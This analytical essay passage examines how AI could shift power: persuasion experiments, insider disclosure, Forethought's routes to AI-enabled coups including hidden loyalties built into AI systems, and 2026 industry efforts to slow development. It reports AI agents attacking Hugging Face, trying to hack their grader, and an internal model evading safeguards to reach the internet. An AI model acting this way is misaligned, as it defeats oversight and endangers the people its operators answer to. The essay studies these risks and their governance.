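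Agreement is also not enough for joint action, since workers who agree on a strike may still leave the striking to others. AI could help by finding sympathizers, answering their questions and showing them how many others have committed. Knowing that number matters a great deal if consent and refusal are contingent in Levi's sense. But even perfect organization cannot make people harder to replace, so organization is most useful while people still have something to withhold or can use it to win elections.

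### Persuasion, and who would control it

Campaigns and strikes also depend on persuading people to join. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table compares the effect of each human group with that of a neutral chat about something else:

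| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but did not clearly improve their results.

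AI's advantage in persuasion came mainly from volume. It answered within a second and wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. People were poor at noticing which persuaders gave them false information.

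In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. A temporary change of mind could still decide a vote or bring people out for a one-day strike, but it would be less useful for a strike that has to last for months. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few people outside an experiment will spend 14 minutes discussing politics with a stranger.

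Cheap AI persuasion could help a small charity or a new union that cannot afford professional campaigners. It could help governments and large companies more, since they can pay for the best systems and can already reach millions of people. Labelling AI-generated messages may not protect the public much. In research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, such labels did not make the messages less persuasive.

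Equal access to AI would not fully solve this, because the companies that build the models can decide which positions people may use them to argue for. Even if a union and an employer paid the same price for the same model, the company could let the employer use it to defend a pay cut but stop the union from using it to recruit for a strike.

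## How AI could change the power of small networks

A small network that wants to settle a crisis needs information, expertise, staff to carry out its decisions, speed, and enough mutual trust to strike a deal. AI could supply plenty of the first three. It would increase speed less than one might expect, and it could damage trust.

| Need | What AI does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies it, by reading more records than any staff could | It can't read what people keep from it |
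| Expertise | Supplies it cheaply, at any hour | Officials still have to judge whether the answer is right |
| Staff | Supplies them for office work, and later perhaps for physical work | Robots lag behind software |
| Speed | Supplies faster analysis | Leaders still need time to agree, and the crisis may move faster too |
| Mutual trust | Leaves it scarce, and may damage it | Good forgeries make it harder to know who is calling |

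More information would not have settled every past crisis. In October 1962, American analysts could count the missile sites in U-2 photographs, but they could not tell from the photographs what Khrushchev would accept in return for removing the missiles.

AI could also change who influences officials by making expert advice easier to get. In Haas's account of the ozone treaty, atmospheric scientists had influence because ministers were unsure and needed their advice. A minister who can ask an AI system may need scientists less, and some of the scientists' influence would pass to the company that trained the system.

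### Staff who refuse, resign or talk

Staff also restrain the people they work for. They can resign, tell outsiders what is going on, or refuse orders, as German officials did during the Kapp Putsch.

Unlike a strike, a disclosure needs only one person, who doesn't have to wait for colleagues to join but faces the consequences alone. Suppose an illegal plan requires 100 officials, and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is about 13 percent. If AI does the work of 95 of them and doesn't expose the plan, only five people are needed, and the chance of secrecy rises to about 90 percent.

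AI systems could also refuse or report, but copies of one model are a weaker check than their number suggests. Officials each make their own judgment, whereas copies of the same model will probably all make the same one. If the model would expose the plan, its leader can't find a more compliant copy, but if it wouldn't, adding copies doesn't make exposure more likely.

Disclosure can wreck good plans as well as bad ones. Kennedy's secret promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey might have collapsed if an aide had leaked it during the Cuban missile crisis.

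Staff at AI companies have already tried to act as a check on their employers. In 2024, The Hill reported on a letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signers wrote that while governments lacked effective oversight of the companies, staff were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Six signed anonymously.

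In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits the resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. He may exaggerate its effect, since several real attacks by AI agents that summer could also have raised concern. But people listened to Coxon because he had worked inside AI companies, and a company with few human employees would have few insiders who could give such a warning.

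### Three routes to a coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, they write, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

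1. A leader replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. In one of their scenarios, a government hurries to deploy military robots during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first.
2. Someone gives AI systems a hidden loyalty. The systems appear to serve an army or a ministry but would side with another person in a crisis. An executive at a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this.
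3. A few people keep the strongest systems for themselves. They could then plan, persuade and develop weapons far better than anyone who might stop them.

The three can reinforce one another. For example, a company head whose AI researchers obeyed only him could have them build hidden loyalties into the systems they developed.

All this assumes AI much more capable than today's, able to surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber attack, and eventually to run robots that could replace soldiers. Forethought notes that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. The first two routes also require governments or armies to have put such systems in important positions.

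The argument does not require a single leading developer, although according to the paper, having only one would make a coup significantly more likely. It also does not depend on whether developers solve the alignment problem of making AI pursue the goals they intend. An aligned system could serve one person's goals, and a misaligned one might help that person take power and then take it from him.

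The report estimates that by 2030 an AI project could run one to ten billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Each would work about five times a person's hours, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. These numbers are speculative and assume that the systems will use computing power as efficiently as the human brain, which nobody has shown.

The first route seems the most plausible of the three. It needs no secret technique, and a head of state often has a legitimate claim to command the armed forces, so he could ask for obedient machines without announcing any wish to rule alone. The second is harder to assess. According to the report, deception in current systems is basic and easy to discover, and hiding a secret loyalty in a prominent system would now be very difficult, but it will probably get easier once AI does most AI research and few people are watching.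 Detection methods should improve too, and the report cannot establish whether they will improve faster than methods of concealment.

### Would the safeguards work?

Forethought recommends that developers train their AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and check them for hidden loyalties. Developers should also share what they know about their models' capabilities, give several independent groups access to the strongest ones, and protect the models even from senior executives. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, build their own technical expertise, and make sure no single person can direct enough of the armed forces' AI to stage a coup. Governments should also avoid merging AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

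A powerful leader could try to remove these protections before using the systems. The paper accepts this, but replies that he could not remove all of them alone, and that he might never consider a coup unless he saw a clear opportunity. It also argues that powerful people have good reason to agree on protections now, while none of them knows who would end up in control. This last argument is persuasive only while nobody is far ahead, because a company that expected to win would have less to fear from a world without rules.

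Splitting procurement among several suppliers protects an army less than it appears to. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10 percent chance of selling systems with a hidden loyalty. Moving from one supplier to three raises the chance that the army has at least some compromised systems from 10 percent to about 27 percent. If one of the three batches is compromised, the other two-thirds of the army's systems would probably remain loyal, but that helps only if they can intervene and do so. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup because nobody stopped them.

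### Rivals and open models

If many people have strong AI, they can keep one another in check. But a few companies control frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. Forethought reports that by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Alberto wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated, though this is one commentator's impression, and Google, Meta and xAI were still competing with them. Each new generation costs more to build than the last, which makes it hard for newcomers to catch up.

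Open models, which anyone can download, spread capability much further. They have tended to trail the best released systems by months rather than years, so a newspaper or a small country could soon have much of the capability that a leading company sells today.

That protection is real but limited in two ways. First, the public is further behind than a comparison of released models suggests, because companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. If AI research speeds up, a lead of a few months could mean an enormous difference in capability. Second, a newspaper that downloads a model can afford to run only a handful of copies, while the company that owns the data centres can run millions.

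Outside auditors can narrow the first gap by reporting which AI systems a company has before it starts selling them. They need access to the training process as well as the finished system, or they could miss a loyalty that somebody built into it during training.

### Why agreement among elites could get harder

A capable network can still fail to agree. Some AI crises might leave leaders much less time than the central bankers had after Lehman. If an attack by AI systems spread within minutes, leaders would not have time for a conference call. They would have to let their own systems respond under instructions they had agreed on earlier, and hope those instructions suited the situation.

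Open models would also increase the number of people who can cause a crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev could end the Cuban Missile Crisis with a deal because they controlled nearly all the weapons that mattered. No two leaders could make a deal on behalf of everyone who has downloaded a powerful model.

AI forgery could also make members of small networks doubt the messages they receive. When Khrushchev's second, tougher letter arrived in 1962, some of Kennedy's advisers wondered whether hardliners in Moscow had overruled him. Today they might also wonder whether the letter was an AI forgery. The central bankers arranged their swap lines by phone and email, and a governor who receives such a call now has more reason to check the voice. The governor can call back on a known number, so forgery need not end cooperation among people who already have secure channels, but it could make them less willing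 to deal with anyone new.

Leaders also have to control the AI that works for them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Soviet officers also acted without Moscow's permission when they shot down a U-2. An AI workforce would remove some of the old reasons for disobedience, such as conscience, but it could disobey for reasons its owners did not foresee.

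### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

AI developers spent the second half of 2026 trying to act together. Most said progress might soon need to slow down, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory.

Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3, because the technology is safer. If both race, each gets 2. A company that races while the other slows down gets 4 and leaves its rival with 1. Racing gives a company the higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. With a penalty of 2 for racing, slowing down gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. But somebody has to notice that a company is racing and have the power to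 punish it.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) later listed 1,171 signatories. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so the statement had support from senior leaders in the industry. Even so, a copy of the list from the first day shows 267 anonymous signatories, almost a quarter of the total (akrolsmir, 2026).

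Amodei went further in his September essay. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents.
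2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Agreeing on a slower pace is much easier than agreeing on a limit. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the whole plan.

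But President Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", Alberto reports. Amodei had given China some reason for suspicion. He wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible and thought a global agreement on pace unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

### What was binding

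On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The accord created no new legal requirements, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

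The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's strongest wording on legislation, which is that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The four promises concern safety checks, so a company could keep all of them and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

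The talks with China did not limit the pace of AI development either. In September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and towards further cooperation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the hotline but wants to keep controls on exports to China. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, as nearly happened in 1962, but it does not require either country to develop AI more slowly.

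The binding rules on companies came mostly from the states. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an October analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions state laws that require safety plans and reports of serious incidents, and in Illinois safety audits. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with similar aims. On 4 October Trump created an interagency Super Intelligence Force, whose report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, or about the start of February 2027. Private plaintiffs had also sued AI companies under antitrust law, alleging that they had coordinated to slow down. The companies therefore faced more legal risk from slowing down together than from racing.

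The most concrete steps since October have been unilateral. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November it announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused most training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet.

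These pauses show that the prisoner's dilemma is too simple a model, because a leading company can slow down alone for a few weeks without putting itself at a serious disadvantage. The pauses don't show that it could do so for a year, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during the delay.

Amodei now wants Congress to act, and says only a law can make every company comply. He proposes outside testing, a regulator able to block dangerous models, and a wait of about 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to improve the next one. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied within hours in *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which developers could raise as their safeguards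 improved. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the earlier article, points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Checking compliance would be difficult too. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate it differently. AI regulators don't yet have a measure as good as the one available to the ozone negotiators, who could count the tonnes of CFCs leaving a factory.

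The companies' position resembles DuPont's in 1986. They expect regulation, are ahead of most competitors, and would rather have rules that bind everyone than restrain only themselves. As with ozone, a few companies control most of what matters, and a slower pace would require little of the public. But three months after the chief executives agreed in principle, there was still no common limit and no law to enforce one.

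### What part the public played

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people had signed. No prohibition followed. The July statement had about a fortieth as many signatures, and its demands were much smaller. Within two months, the chief executives were publicly endorsing a slowdown.

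The employees did not necessarily cause this. Several of the executives had signed the statement themselves, and Amodei attributes his change of mind to the speed of progress and the Hugging Face attack. But the employees do have some leverage, because AI companies still need researchers and compete hard for them. They may soon lose that leverage, since the automation of AI research that the statement warns about would make many of its signatories replaceable.

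Elected representatives took part mainly by making appeals. In a letter of 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on slowing down (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their laws already required safety measures, but they had to rely on persuasion to influence the pace of development.

Some of the decisions were also made out of public view. In August the White House agreed with leading companies on a voluntary system for reviewing new models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House planned to share the details only with selected companies and not publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Secrecy is easier to defend for the Fed's calls in the weeks after Lehman collapsed than for a standing review system.

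Public concern probably mattered in the background. UA.News quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that business loses power over an issue as it becomes politically important. That fits the ozone case, in which alarm about the Antarctic hole made regulation more likely. The effect of public concern is harder to show for 2026, because the public, employees and executives were all reacting to the same incidents.

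### Solving a problem or staying in charge

Critics doubt that the companies should be running this effort. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors.

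The executives' public warnings about power don't show whether they want to limit their own, because people who wanted to be trusted with more power would say the same things. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January Amodei described AI companies themselves as the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that in September Altman warned against power concentrating in a single person or company.

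Sacrifices are more informative, though they can be hard to measure. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of training. Its share price rose 16 percent on the day it announced the delay, but that day the shares also joined a major index and a broker recommended them, so we can't tell what investors thought of the delay. A slowdown might even help the leading companies financially, because each new generation of models costs more to build.

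A better test is whether restrictions apply to what the companies do internally. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. This could prevent some misuse, but it would also widen the gap between people inside the companies and everyone else, which is the exclusive access that Forethought fears. Anthropic's 14-day wait instead restricts the company's own use of its strongest model. The wait is very short, but it is the right kind of rule for a network that doesn't want to entrench itself.

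It also matters whether newcomers can join on the same terms and whether outsiders can end the arrangement. Any country could join the ozone treaty. The Fed's emergency lending in 2008 shrank on its own once the panic passed. A system for pacing AI development has no natural end, since there may always be a more capable model to worry about, so it would need an expiry date or a legislature that could repeal it against the companies' wishes.

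Embedded evaluators could provide some of the evidence. They would partly replace the staff whom AI displaces, as insiders who can tell the public what they see. So far, though, they are there at the companies' invitation. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if its security is not good enough by January. If the evaluators disagree with the company about whether it is, their ability to publish their objections and keep their access will show how independent they are.
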